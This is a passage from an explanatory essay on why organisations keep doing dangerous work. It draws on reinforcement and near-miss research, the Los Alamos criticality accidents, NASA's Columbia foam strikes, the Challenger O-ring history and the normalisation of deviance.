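People sometimes explain persistence in dangerous work by intermittent reinforcement, the psychologists' term for rewarding an action only some of the time. Ferster and Skinner's *Schedules of Reinforcement* (1957) records how pigeons behaved under many such arrangements. Animals fed for every peck stop pecking fairly soon after the food stops, while those fed only now and then continue for much longer, probably because they are used to long gaps without food.

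Rewards in research are often intermittent too. Most experiments fail and a few are very successful, so a scientist who has already worked through several years without success has little reason to treat another such year as a signal to stop. Intermittent reinforcement is a good explanation of why teams persist with work that rarely succeeds.

Hazardous research can reward organisations quite regularly, since the data arrive and the rockets fly, while the harm comes rarely and irregularly. Irregular rewards make people and animals more persistent, but they are a poor explanation of persistence when only the penalty is irregular. Irregular penalties have less effect than regular ones. Azrin and Holz, who reviewed the animal experiments in 1966, concluded that punishment suppresses behaviour best when it follows every response. Experiments on enforcing safety rules likewise suggest that small,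 frequent penalties work better than large, rare ones.

A single research programme can produce a breakthrough every few years and an accident every few decades. Its staff would then have learned to keep working through long periods without success, but would have learned very little about the danger because accidents are so rare.

### From students to professionals

Most participants in these experiments were students playing for small sums, and the rare event often happened one time in five or ten. Engineers and virologists have training, colleagues, written risk estimates and much more to lose. Olschewski and colleagues (2023), in *The future of decisions from experience*, call for experiments that better reflect real decisions, which suggests that much of the evidence still comes from simple button-pressing tasks.

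Written risk estimates may protect people less than one would hope. Erev (2024), in *On the description-experience gap, and human reaction to dynamic systems*, reviews experiments in which people were told the odds and also saw the results of their choices. People who knew that a gamble carried a 1-in-20 chance of a loss avoided it at first, but came to prefer it after fewer than five rounds of feedback. Most then behaved as if they believed "it won't happen to me." An engineer who has read the official risk figure and then watched a dozen successful tests is in a similar position.

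Other results suggest that the effect may be weaker at work. Organisations rarely have a perfectly safe option, since stopping a vaccine programme or grounding a fleet has its own dangers. Wulff and colleagues found little or no gap when both options were risky. Staff also tend to compare a method they have used for years with one they have only read about. Tiede, Gaissmaier and Pachur (2025), in *Is There a Description–Experience Gap in Choices*, tested this kind of mixed choice and found that people weighed the described and the experienced option in the same way. However, they measured how people weighed outcomes they had seen, and weighing those correctly does not help someone account for an accident they have never seen.

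According to *Hot Stove Effect*, a summary of research on the subject, Dittmar and Duchin (2016) traced the careers of chief executives and chief financial officers. Those who had worked at a company that went bankrupt or suffered some other financial shock later ran their companies with less debt and invested less. The study shows that the pattern is not confined to students, but it does not prove that the experience changed these managers, because they may have differed from others in other ways.

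The effect of small samples is the most certain to apply to research organisations, because the chance of missing a rare event does not depend on who is choosing. An experienced researcher who runs 20 trials has the same 82% chance of missing a 1-in-100 event as a first-year student. Expertise helps only if it adds evidence from outside the expert's own record, such as a theory of how the system fails or reports of accidents elsewhere. The reliance on recent outcomes is less certain to apply, since it appeared only when people chose when to stop sampling, although research teams usually do decide for themselves when they have tested enough.

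### Hand-assembled experiments at Los Alamos

Few people have understood a hazard better than the physicists at Los Alamos, the American laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. To learn how close an assembly of nuclear material was to criticality, the point at which a chain reaction sustains itself, they stood next to it and brought it nearly to that point by hand while watching their instruments. Feynman, who worked there during the war, compared such experiments to tickling the tail of a sleeping dragon.

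The Los Alamos scientists who ran the criticality experiments had warnings from their own work as well as from theory. Otto Frisch, who led the group, once nearly set off a runaway reaction by leaning over an assembly, because his body reflected neutrons back into it. In June 1945 another assembly unexpectedly went critical and exposed several people to nonfatal doses of radiation, but the experiments continued.

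On the evening of 21 August 1945, less than a week after Japan announced its surrender, a 24-year-old physicist named Harry Daghlian went back to the laboratory to continue an experiment. He broke the safety rules by working alone, with only a guard in the room. He dropped a heavy brick onto the assembly, which started a chain reaction, and he died 25 days later.

The laboratory tightened its rules to require at least two participants, at least two instruments that gave audible warnings, and a plan for what to do if something went wrong. Staff also began discussing equipment they could operate from a distance, but they continued to work by hand in the meantime.

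Louis Slotin, who had sat with his colleague Daghlian in hospital, became the laboratory's expert in one of these experiments and performed it about a dozen times, often in front of an audience. Enrico Fermi reportedly warned Slotin and others that they would be dead within a year if they carried on that way. On 21 May 1946, Slotin was demonstrating the experiment to his intended successor. Others used spacers to keep two parts of the assembly from closing, but Slotin relied on the blade of a screwdriver, and it slipped. He died nine days later. The seven other people in the room survived the accident.

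Slotin could have learned very little from his own record. If each demonstration had carried a 1-in-20 chance of a fatal slip, an invented but appallingly high figure, he would still have had a 54% chance of getting through a dozen unharmed. But he cannot have overlooked the danger because he had never seen it, as the students who never drew the large loss did, since he had watched a friend die of it. More likely, his own recent successes influenced him more than one death eight months earlier. He may also have felt that Daghlian's accident was different, because Daghlian was working alone and dropped a brick, and that the new rules had dealt with it. The bravado colleagues saw in him would also explain his behaviour, as would time pressure, since the laboratory was preparing for bomb tests in the Pacific that summer.

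The hot stove effect makes people cautious about what has hurt them personally. It did not protect the Los Alamos laboratory after August 1945, because the person with the strongest reason to avoid these experiments was dead, and the decision to continue fell to people who had so far been unharmed. The same reason may apply to other deadly work.

The rule against working alone did not stop the screwdriver from slipping. After Slotin's death, the laboratory ended hand assembly, and by 1947 its physicists were running such experiments by remote control from about a quarter of a mile away. Remote control made the physicists safer without requiring them to judge the odds better. A remotely operated assembly called Godiva went out of control in 1954 and again in 1957, and both accidents damaged the equipment but injured no one.

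## Near misses counted as successes

Otto Frisch nearly set off a runaway reaction at Los Alamos when he leaned over an assembly, but nobody was hurt and the experiments went on. In principle, near misses like this solve the problem of learning from rare accidents, because they happen more often and kill nobody. If a laboratory has thirty near misses for every serious accident, it has thirty times as many events to learn from.

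Because a near miss ends without disaster, people can treat it as a warning or as another success. Experiments suggest that they often treat it as a success.

### The lucky manager

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a fictional manager of an unmanned space mission who had skipped some checks to save time. Some participants read that the mission went well. Others read that a design flaw caused trouble after launch, but the spacecraft survived because the sun happened to be in the right place. The rest read that the flaw ended the mission.

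Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and rated the manager whose mission failed significantly lower. Yet the lucky manager had more in common with the one who failed, because both had launched a spacecraft with a serious flaw and only the position of the sun made their outcomes different. An organisation that promotes people on ratings like these will promote some lucky managers along with careful ones, and nobody will investigate the flaw.

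Later experiments tested what people do once they know about a near miss. Participants ran a simulated Mars rover from day to day and could look up estimates of the likelihood of wheel damage. According to the Dillon and Tinsley online supplement, everyone in one experiment read the same failure data, but one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. People with near-miss information tended to choose the riskier option.

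Dillon and Tinsley concluded that people felt safer after a near miss without necessarily lowering their estimate of the chance of failure. They had also considered whether people were sensibly inferring that a rover which had survived before was tougher than the data implied. The students who overestimated the chance of a large loss and gambled anyway were similarly acting against their own estimates. Dillon and Tinsley guess that the feeling of safety comes from association and the estimate from applying rules. If so, showing a manager the correct probability will not do much to counteract the feeling of safety that follows a run of lucky escapes.

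*Construal level theory and risky decision making following near‐miss events* (Kirshner, 2021) links riskier choices after near misses to base-rate neglect, the tendency to focus on the details of a particular case and overlook how often such cases go wrong.

### "It didn't happen" and "it almost happened"

Near misses can also frighten people. If a storm brings down a tree one metre from a house, the owner can conclude either that the house stands up well to storms or that it was nearly crushed.

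In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found that people who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger next time and took fewer precautions. Seeing it as a disaster that almost happened counteracted this and led people to take more precautions. The pattern held for decisions about leaving home before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in the hurricane season and running an oil rig with a storm approaching, and among people with different amounts of real experience of the hazard. The experiments covered only good outcomes that depended on chance, so they did not test cases such as a last-minute rescue by a skilled crew.

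Dillon, in *Close encounters*, calls the first kind of near miss "resilient" and the second "vulnerable". How people read an event depends partly on its facts, because visible damage makes it easier to imagine something worse. *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2015) reports a hurricane experiment in which people who knew of an earlier near miss with no harmful consequences were less likely to protect themselves than people who knew of one with obvious damage, or of none at all. Their general willingness to take risks was the same, but they felt more optimistic. This is a problem for hazardous programmes because near misses that cause no visible damage are probably the most common kind.

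It is less clear how much of this carries over to real decisions. Dillon describes a study by Dow and Cutter of two hurricanes that threatened South Carolina in 1996. Many people evacuated before the first, which struck North Carolina instead, but this false alarm played only a minor part in their decisions when the second approached. Heinrich, Seifert and Then (2019), in *Near-losses in insurance markets*, found that narrowly escaping a loss changed how much insurance people bought and sold when they were unsure what others would do, but not how they valued insurance individually. The effect therefore seems to depend on the setting, and a laboratory scenario that takes a few minutes to read is a poor guide to its size in an organisation where people discuss an incident for weeks.

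### Which near misses airlines learn from

Airlines are a harder test for the theory because they study near misses more closely than almost anyone. They also have few accidents left to learn from. In *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses*, Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016) put the risk on American commercial flights at 0.003 deaths per 100 million passengers.

According to The Daily Universe's *BYU study shows inspecting airline near misses could improve safety* (2016), airlines made safety improvements after their own accidents and after accidents at other airlines, but near misses led to changes only when the risk was obvious. Claims Journal's *Airlines Aren't Learning Enough From Near Misses* (2016) reports that airlines paid attention to fires on board and ice on the wings, both of which had caused accidents before. They did not look closely at events that had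 not yet caused one, such as an aircraft rolling on the runway when it should have been stationary.

Airlines can't investigate every small irregularity, and a fire probably is more dangerous than a slowly rolling aircraft. Accident history is one sensible way to decide what to investigate first. But an airline that relies on it alone will learn about each new danger from a crash, which the study of near misses is supposed to prevent. Research programmes are in a worse position because a new technology has no past accidents to consult.

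### Foam strikes on the space shuttle

The loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003 followed more than twenty years of near misses that NASA had photographed, measured and filed. The shuttle's external tank held extremely cold propellants, and a layer of foam kept ice from forming on it, because ice could break off during launch and hit the orbiter, the winged craft that carried the crew. But pieces of the foam also broke off during launch.

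According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the original design rules did not allow the tank to shed debris that could endanger the crew. The orbiter's heat protection only had to withstand impacts of up to 0.006 foot-pounds, roughly the energy of an American penny dropped from one foot. Debris damaged *Columbia* so badly on the first shuttle flight, in 1981, that technicians had to replace more than 300 tiles. Engineers said afterwards that they would have had difficulty clearing the flight if they had known about the debris beforehand. Over the life of the programme, orbiters returned with an average of 143 marks in their tiles.

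The worst near miss was in December 1988, when material from the nose of a booster hit *Atlantis*. Its commander, Robert Gibson, looked at the damage through a camera on the robot arm and thought the orbiter "looked like it had been blasted by a shotgun." Inspectors later counted 707 marks and found one tile missing. The aluminium under that tile happened to be unusually thick because it covered an antenna. Gibson told the board that the heat of re-entry might have burned through thinner metal. NASA was already switching to an improved material for the booster's nose, so it closed the matter before the next flight.

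Some of the largest pieces of foam came from the left bipod ramp, a hand-shaped block where the orbiter was attached to the tank.

| Launch | Foam lost from the left ramp | What NASA did |
|---|---|---|
| June 1983 | A piece 19 by 12 inches | Repaired the tiles and closed the problem |
| January 1990 | Part of the ramp, along with foam near it | Made small holes in the foam to let trapped gas out |
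| June 1992 | A piece about 26 by 10 inches, with the largest area of tile damage so far | One office called it an accepted risk, another said it was no safety issue |
| October 1992 | A corner 8 by 4 inches | Did not notice until 2003 |
| March 1994 | A piece 1 by 3 inches | Did not notice until 2003 |
| October 2002 | A piece 4 by 5 by 12 inches | Asked for a study and kept flying |

In October 2002 the foam struck a booster and tore a hole three inches deep in its insulation. NASA's photo analysts recommended classing the loss as an "in-flight anomaly", as the agency had done with every earlier ramp loss it knew about. That label would have required somebody to solve the problem, or show that it was harmless, before the next launch. Managers instead gave the tank's engineers an "action" to find the cause and propose a remedy. Their report was due on 5 December, after the next shuttle's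 planned launch on 10 November. The deadline later slipped past *Columbia*'s planned launch and return.

The board thought the schedule had probably influenced this choice. A long delay would have kept the space station's crew in orbit beyond their 180-day limit and held up the launch of a new section, one of the agency's main goals.

At the review on 31 October, the manager of the tank project argued that foam had never been a safety problem, because it had not dangerously damaged an orbiter in 112 flights, including three with known ramp losses. The presentation also included the false claim that the ramp's design had not changed. NASA's safety office estimated a 99% chance that the next tank would not lose foam from the same area. The board later put the rate of loss at about one flight in ten. The safety office had treated the left and right ramps alike, although only the left had ever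 lost foam, omitted three known losses, and counted flights without usable pictures as flights without foam loss. The reviewers settled on "accepted risk", and NASA launched the next shuttle without changing the tank.

*Columbia* launched on 16 January 2003. According to the investigation board's executive summary, published by Spaceflight Now, the physical cause of its loss was a piece of foam that came off the external tank's left ramp 81.7 seconds after launch and broke open the front edge of the left wing. NASA staff saw the strike on film the next day. Engineers tried three times to get military pictures of the orbiter, but shuttle managers declined to pursue them. Managers also decided against asking the crew to look for damage. Mission control had asked the *Atlantis* crew to do so in 1988, although *Columbia* had no robot arm to help with an inspection. On 1 February, hot gas entered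 the wing during re-entry and *Columbia* broke apart, killing all seven crew members. The board worked out a repair or rescue that might have saved them if NASA had found the hole early enough.

By then managers already had a reason not to worry, because they had formally accepted foam strikes at the October review. Several later called accepting that reasoning a serious error. If NASA had classed the October strike as an anomaly, it would have had to discuss the problem again before *Columbia*'s launch. Instead, the documents for that launch review did not cover it.

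### Robustness or luck

The managers' argument had some merit, because surviving a blow is some evidence that a machine can survive similar ones. But a near miss is evidence both of how often the dangerous event happens and of how likely it is to end in disaster. Survival is reassuring only about how likely the event is to end in disaster.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a piece of ramp foam destroys a shuttle 20% of the time if the wing is fragile and 1% of the time if it is tough. Engineers think the two are equally likely and believe that the ramp loses foam on one flight in 100, so they estimate the risk from this cause at about 1 in 950 per flight. Then they learn that the ramp loses foam on one flight in ten, and that the shuttle has survived all six foam losses so far. The six escapes lower the probability of a fragile wing from 50% to 22%, so each foam loss is about half as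 dangerous as they had thought. But foam losses are ten times as frequent, so the overall risk is about five times their first estimate, or roughly 1 in 200 per flight.

The comparison with 112 flights was also weak because nobody had seen the ramp lose foam on most of them. If all 112 had been fair tests, the rule of three would limit the risk to about 2.7%. But the chance that a ramp loss would destroy a shuttle had to be estimated from the three known losses, and surviving three leaves any probability up to 63% plausible. Counting all six losses before *Columbia*'s last flight, including the two nobody had noticed, would lower the limit only to 39%.

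A better approach is to ask what prevented the disaster and whether it would be there next time. If a researcher tears an outer glove and the inner one protects them, a precaution has worked as intended, but if they tear their only glove and happen to have no cut underneath, they have been lucky. The thick aluminium on *Atlantis* was also luck, because it was there for an antenna and the debris could have removed a tile almost anywhere else. *Evaluating Failures and near Misses in Human Spaceflight History*, a NASA paper, recommends looking for the design decisions and crew actions that averted each disaster. It also warns that a simple count of successes and failures can make a programme with many near misses look more reliable than a healthy one with a single unusual failure.

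It also helps to imagine small changes to the event and ask whether the outcome would still have been good. The foam in October 2002 hit a booster, so it did not test the wing, but on a slightly different path it would have hit the wing. Where the answer is uncertain, engineers can sometimes find out by experiment. After the accident, the board's investigators fired a block of foam at a panel from the front edge of a shuttle wing, and it knocked a hole more than a foot across. NASA could have done that experiment in 1992, without waiting for an accident.

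### Getting people to treat near misses as warnings

Leaders can fairly easily make people more critical of near misses, at least for a short time. *Using organizational messages to improve the recognition of near-miss events on projects* (Dillon, Tinsley and Rogers, 2014) reports three studies with business students and with NASA managers and contractors. Subtle messages that encouraged a sense of accountability, stressed the project's importance or favoured caution made people examine near misses more critically.

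Some evidence also comes from real missions. *Organizational Correctives for Improving Recognition of Near-Miss Events* draws on NASA's reports of anomalies on unmanned missions, which BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* dates to 1989–2010. Staff reported near misses at a higher rate when NASA's leaders emphasised safety over goals such as efficiency, and when more was at stake in the project. The two factors together had an additional effect. The higher rate could have had other causes, since much changed at NASA in those two decades, but in follow-up laboratory experiments each factor also made people better at telling a near miss from a success.

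Dillon and Tinsley regard the failure to hold managers accountable for near misses as a lost chance to learn, and the ratings in their experiment support that. But judging managers more harshly is risky, because a manager who expects blame has a reason to hide the next near miss, which is why many incident-reporting schemes protect the people who use them. Asking managers to explain what prevented the accident, without penalising them for the near miss, would reduce this risk.

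The researchers suggest that airlines pay particular attention to events that the industry once considered unacceptable but now sees often. The space shuttle's foam problem would have fit that description. NASA had reports of foam loss, and for nearly twenty years it classified the losses it noticed from the ramp as problems that needed an answer before the next launch. In 1983, though, NASA accepted the tile repairs as an answer, and the paperwork did not address why the foam had come off.

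## How damage comes to be accepted as normal

NASA had accepted burned rubber seals long before it accepted foam strikes. *Challenger* broke apart in January 1986 because hot gas escaped through a joint in one of its solid-fuel boosters. Engineers had been finding heat damage in those joints since the second shuttle flight, more than four years earlier. Diane Vaughan developed the idea of normalisation of deviance from this record.

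Misreading one near miss does limited harm unless the standard for judging the next one also changes, as it does in Vaughan's account of the shuttle programme. Engineers find unexpected damage after a flight, analyse it and conclude that the machine can tolerate it. Managers formally accept the risk, and when the next shuttle lands safely, people take that as evidence that the analysis was right. When slightly worse damage appears, they compare it with the damage they have already accepted instead of with the original design, which allowed none. As Roberto puts it, the "unexpected became the expected became the accepted." The cycle is hard to notice from the inside because nobody has to hide anything or skip an analysis.

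### Burned seals, 1977 to 1986

Each booster had four stacked steel segments, with a nozzle at the bottom. Two rubber O-rings, each a little over a quarter inch thick, sealed every joint. The primary ring had to hold back the gas, and the secondary ring was a backup. A layer of putty was supposed to keep hot gas from touching either ring.

The first unexpected result came in 1977, before any shuttle flew. According to the Presidential Commission that investigated the Challenger accident, engineers tested a booster case by filling it with water at high pressure. Thiokol, which made the boosters, had calculated that pressure would tighten the joints, but they opened by up to 0.052 inches. Thiokol doubted that the opening would cause serious trouble. Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre wanted a redesign, and in a 1979 memo they called Thiokol's position "completely unacceptable". In 1980 NASA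 approved the joint with larger rings and thicker shims.

Before each launch, managers held a series of readiness reviews to decide whether the shuttle could fly. An appendix to the Presidential Commission's report lists the damage found after each flight and how the next reviews assessed it. These are the main steps.

| Launch | Damage to the O-rings | What managers did about it |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 (2nd flight) | 0.053 inches burned off a primary ring between two segments | Did not discuss it at the next flight's reviews |
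| February 1984 (10th) | About 0.04 inches off two primary rings | Called the erosion "acceptable" |
| August 1984 (12th) | Up to 0.046 inches, and the first soot behind a primary ring | Called it "allowable" |
| January 1985 (15th) | Soot past primary rings in both boosters, and the first sign of heat on a secondary ring | Called it an "acceptable risk" |
| April 1985 (17th) | 0.171 inches off a primary ring at the nozzle, and 0.032 inches off the ring behind it | Imposed a "launch constraint", then waived it for every flight |
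| August 1985 (20th) | 0.064 inches off a nozzle ring | Described it as "within experience base" |
| October 1985 (22nd) | 0.075 inches off a nozzle ring, and soot past two rings between segments | Said it was within experience they had already accepted |
| 12 January 1986 (24th) | Burning at two joints and soot at a third | Reported no anomalies, three days after launch |

The judgement that erosion was "acceptable" rested on two numbers. Thiokol calculated that a jet of gas through a hole in the putty could burn away at most 0.090 inches of a ring. In the laboratory, a ring with 0.095 inches missing still sealed at three times the booster's pressure. That left a margin of about 5% for a kind of damage the designers had meant to rule out altogether. At the hearings Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, agreed that nobody had originally expected any erosion and that it was a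 bad sign. He also agreed that when erosion went beyond the expected maximum, he had let the shuttle fly because he thought some margin remained.

The O-ring erosion in April 1985 was nearly twice the calculated maximum. Thiokol had assumed that a ring would seal before the gas burned it, but this one never sealed. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, suggested to Mulloy that if the analysis had failed for the nozzle joint, he should have doubted it for the other joints too, but NASA had blamed the leak check.

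After stacking a booster, technicians pumped air between the two rings to check that they sealed. At low pressure the putty could hold the air in and hide a faulty ring, so NASA raised the pressure in steps from 50 to 200 pounds per square inch. The higher pressure blew holes in the putty, and in flight those holes focused the hot gas into jets that cut the rings. Only one of the first nine flights had damage at the joints between segments. After the test pressure there reached 200, more than half of the flights did. At the nozzle, the share of flights with damage rose from 12% to 56% and then to 88% as the test pressure increased.

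Engineers knew about this side effect and accepted more burning in return for greater certainty that each ring could seal, which may even have been the right trade. But the side effect also gave everybody an innocent explanation for the rising damage, and NASA's chosen remedy for the worst case so far was to raise the pressure at the nozzle again.

The secondary ring made all this easier to accept. By 1982, tests had convinced Marshall's managers that it might not seal once the joint opened, so NASA officially stopped counting it as a backup and listed the loss of the crew as the consequence of a leak in the primary ring. NASA's rules required a backup, but an official waived that requirement on 28 March 1983, a week before the next launch. Managers still believed the secondary ring would work in all but the worst cases, so they thought the danger was much smaller than the one they had formally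 accepted. Their reviews still cited the ring as a reason for flying in 1985.

Mulloy understood the launch constraint as a duty to discuss the problem before each flight rather than a ban on launching, and he waived it six times in a row. In December 1985 Thiokol asked NASA to close the problem, although its engineers were still looking for a solution. The Thiokol manager who drafted the request told the commission he had done so "because I was asked to do it." Marshall's staff recorded the problem as closed on 23 January 1986, by mistake according to Mulloy, and *Challenger* flew five days later without a waiver.

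### The night before the launch

The forecast for the morning of Challenger's launch, 28 January 1986, was about 31°F (−1°C). On the coldest launch until then, in January 1985, the rubber O-rings that sealed the booster joints had been at 53°F (12°C), and more soot had got past them than on any other flight. Thiokol's engineers had since tested how well the rubber springs back when the metal around it moves. At 100°F, a ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had still not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test. In a real booster, the rings had to seal within a fraction of a second.

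Engineers and managers in Utah, Alabama and Florida discussed the cold by telephone that evening. According to testimony collected by the Presidential Commission, Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, first recommended that NASA not launch below 53°F. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol seal specialist, said that sealing a joint with a cold ring was like shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. When asked to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't. Another participant pointed out that soot had also got past the rings in October 1985, when the temperature was 75°F.

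Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights under the old rules, and that a 53°F limit might ground the shuttle until April. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol's team asked for five minutes to confer and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson repeated their objections until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager in the room, then asked Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat." Four managers, including Lund, decided that the temperature data were inconclusive and that Thiokol would recommend launching.

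NASA had reasons to object to the 53°F limit. It was simply the temperature of the coldest launch on record, and an O-ring had sealed in two laboratory tests at 30°F. Even Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, who argued for a delay, understood the objection. But he could not see why anyone would accept a launch below 40°F, which he believed was the lowest temperature for which the booster was supposedly qualified.

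Much depended on the burden of proof, that is, whether work stops until someone shows it is safe or continues until someone shows it is dangerous. At an ordinary review, Thiokol had to convince NASA that its boosters were ready. On the evening before the Challenger launch, the roles switched, though Thiokol's Robert Lund realised this only days later. "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready," he testified.

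Feynman, who sat on the commission, pointed out that Thiokol could not have proved that the joints would fail. Five of the six joints between *Challenger*'s booster segments held, so cold did not make every joint fail. But NASA could not have proved that the launch was safe either, since 24 successful flights still left a risk of up to 12% plausible. When evidence is this limited, neither side can prove its case, so the outcome depends largely on which side is required to.

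### The flights missing from the plot

The people on the call looked at temperature. Cherry's teaching note in *Challenger* reproduces the plot they used and the opening of a later paper by the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley. The plot had seven points, one for each flight with heat damage at the joints between segments. Damage had occurred at both low and high temperatures, with no obvious trend. The engineers had left out the flights without damage because they thought those flights were uninformative.

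All of the flights missing from the plot had taken place at 66°F or above. In the full data, all four launches at 63°F or below had damage, compared with three of the twenty warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones only about once in 300 times. The engineers were also unlucky. Cherry wonders whether people would have seen the right trend, even in the incomplete plot, if the October 1985 flight had one affected ring instead of two.

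Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley published their full analysis in 1989 as *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle*. They estimated how the chance of damage changed with temperature, using data from the 23 earlier flights whose boosters NASA had recovered, and then how likely both rings in a joint were to fail. At 31°F, they put the chance of a catastrophic failure at 13% or more. Waiting for a 60°F day would have reduced it to about 2%.

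The 13% estimate is rough because it extends the trend to 22 degrees below the coldest previous launch. The statisticians also knew which part had failed, while NASA's managers in 1986 had many other parts to consider. But the managers did not need an exact figure to choose between flying that morning and waiting for warmer weather. If the lower estimate is about right, this type of joint alone carried a risk of about 1 in 50 on a mild day, which is 2,000 times the 1 in 100,000 that some managers had claimed for the whole shuttle.

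Counting the 24 safe landings could not reveal the effect of cold, because each counted as a success whatever the weather. The damage record was more useful because it showed on which flights the seals had worked as designed and on which they had come closer to failing. NASA had collected that information at some expense, by recovering the boosters from the sea and taking them apart.

IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) describes NASA's resistance to calculating risks as probabilities and quotes the agency's former head of reliability, Will Willoughby: "Statistics don't count for anything." After the accident, a National Academies committee advising NASA on how to rank dangerous faults used the shuttle's O-rings as a worked example.

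### Production pressure

Production pressure helps explain why NASA was in such a hurry. It is the pressure from schedules, budgets and rivals to spend less time on safety. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported the commission's finding that NASA had been cutting its safety programmes while "unrelenting pressure" for more flights was building.

Cost had also influenced the joint from the beginning. NASA chose Thiokol as its booster contractor in 1973. Its evaluators had ranked Thiokol's proposal last of four on design and development, but it was the cheapest. By 1985 the pressure was also affecting the repair. NASA launched nine shuttles that year, while Thiokol's team for fixing the seals could count on about eight to ten committed engineers. In October one Thiokol manager, Robert Ebeling, began a progress report with the word "HELP!" and complained that people were delaying the team "by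 every possible means."

The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen proposed a general model of this pull in 1997. He described the possible ways of doing a job as an area with three edges. The organisation runs out of money beyond the first edge, its staff cannot cope with the workload beyond the second, and the system fails beyond the third. Managers cut costs to move away from the first edge, and staff find easier methods to move away from the second. Both changes tend to bring the work closer to the third. Little pushes it back, because people can feel a tight budget or a long shift but seldom know how close they are to an accident.

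*A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* (Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues, 2023) notes that Rasmussen also warned against taking past success as proof of safety. William Starbuck and Frances Milliken gave success a larger role in their 1988 study of *Challenger*. On their account, managers take each success as a sign that the safety margin is larger than it needs to be. They trim it to save time or money, and if the next attempt succeeds they trim it again, until something breaks. Starbuck and Milliken counted O-ring erosion on 14 of the 24 flights before the accident, and each of those flights was a success by the usual measure.

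The airline that stretched the greasing interval on its MD-80s fits this description closely. The O-rings fit it less well, because hot gas thinned them and NASA changed its view of how much thinning it could tolerate, rather than choosing thinner rings to save money. An outside auditor looking for drift can spot a maintenance interval that keeps growing. Growing tolerance of damage is harder to spot, because the auditor will mostly find technical analyses, each of which looks like evidence that people are taking the problem seriously.

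### Mistake or gamble?

Vaughan's verdict was "mistake, not misconduct", but many people have read the same history as a gamble, which it would be only if managers knew the joints were hazardous. *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall centre, reports the commission's conclusion that managers at Marshall and Thiokol "had known (or should have known)" of the hazard.

There is real evidence that Thiokol knowingly took a risk. In July 1985 Boisjoly wrote to Lund that people could die if a joint between segments failed in the same way as the nozzle joint had. Earlier that month he warned that NASA might give the contract to a competitor if Thiokol did not solve the problem. The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers changed their recommendation "to accommodate a major customer."

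But the commission also found that neither Thiokol's management nor Marshall's project managers seemed to believe that the O-ring risk was critical. The official who signed the 1983 waiver recalled thinking of the boosters as "one of the least worrisome things" in the programme. Boisjoly himself had been comfortable flying at normal temperatures. Knowingly risking the crew would also have been a strange choice. Thiokol's first suggestion that evening was to wait until noon or the afternoon, so a manager who thought the crew might well die could have avoided most of the danger with a short delay. Mulloy resisted a permanent limit of 53°F, which would have been far more disruptive.

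The evidence therefore fits sincere belief by the managers better than a knowing gamble, but they did little to test that belief. NASA headquarters asked for a formal review of the seals in April 1984 and waited more than a year for the final answer. Nobody plotted the damage from all the flights against temperature. Vaughan's claim that there were "no rule violations", quoted in Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind*, is also open to dispute. The commission found that NASA's procedures required Marshall to report the launch constraint to more senior managers and that Marshall had not done so.

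Vaughan rejected another popular explanation, groupthink, in which members of a close-knit group suppress their doubts in order to agree. Roberto explains that she did so partly because 34 people took part in the discussion and some did not know each other. Groupthink also fits poorly with the testimony, since Thiokol's engineers argued openly for hours. Even if it occurred that evening, it could not explain four years of accepted damage.

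### Shortcuts in hospitals, trains and refineries

Vaughan's idea has spread beyond spaceflight. Sedlar and colleagues searched four databases in 2021 and found 33 works that applied it to safety in high-risk industries, excluding those that discussed only the shuttle disasters. Fourteen were about healthcare, nine were about energy and other process industries, and the rest were about fields such as rail, aviation and firefighting.

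Some of the examples are ordinary. Clinicians disconnect a patient's monitors before the anaesthetic has worn off, to prepare the operating room for the next patient. Train drivers running late have gradually come to interpret caution signals less strictly, and on some routes they drive under caution signals the whole way. Firefighters skip checks before entering a damaged building.

The review combines these accounts into a cycle much like Vaughan's. People get used to a risk and depart from a procedure, nothing bad happens, and the departure becomes the new starting point. Production pressure, leadership, culture and badly designed procedures help keep the cycle going. A new safety device can also contribute, because people who feel better protected may drop an older precaution. NASA's trust in the secondary O-ring had a similar effect.

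Healthcare papers discussed people becoming used to risk less often than papers on the other industries did. Only three of the 14 healthcare papers discussed it, compared with eight of the nine on process industries, although 11 of the healthcare papers discussed production pressure. One likely reason is that a slow or cautious clinician can also hurt patients. A nurse who skips a step to reach a sicker patient sooner may understand the risk and be right to take it.

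These counts reflect what researchers chose to write about, which is weaker evidence than measurements of what causes accidents. Thirteen of the 33 works are conceptual, and most of the others started from an accident, a malpractice claim or a set of incident reports. Sedlar and colleagues did not grade the quality of the studies. Their review is good evidence that people in many industries recognise the pattern, but it cannot show how often the pattern ends in disaster.

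### Counting the drift that does no harm

Perrow's objection, that investigators seldom look at the systems that did not fail, applies to most of this evidence. Harmless drift may well be common. In oil and gas, shortcuts rarely cause serious safety problems and often help a company meet its targets, according to a paper cited by Sedlar and colleagues.

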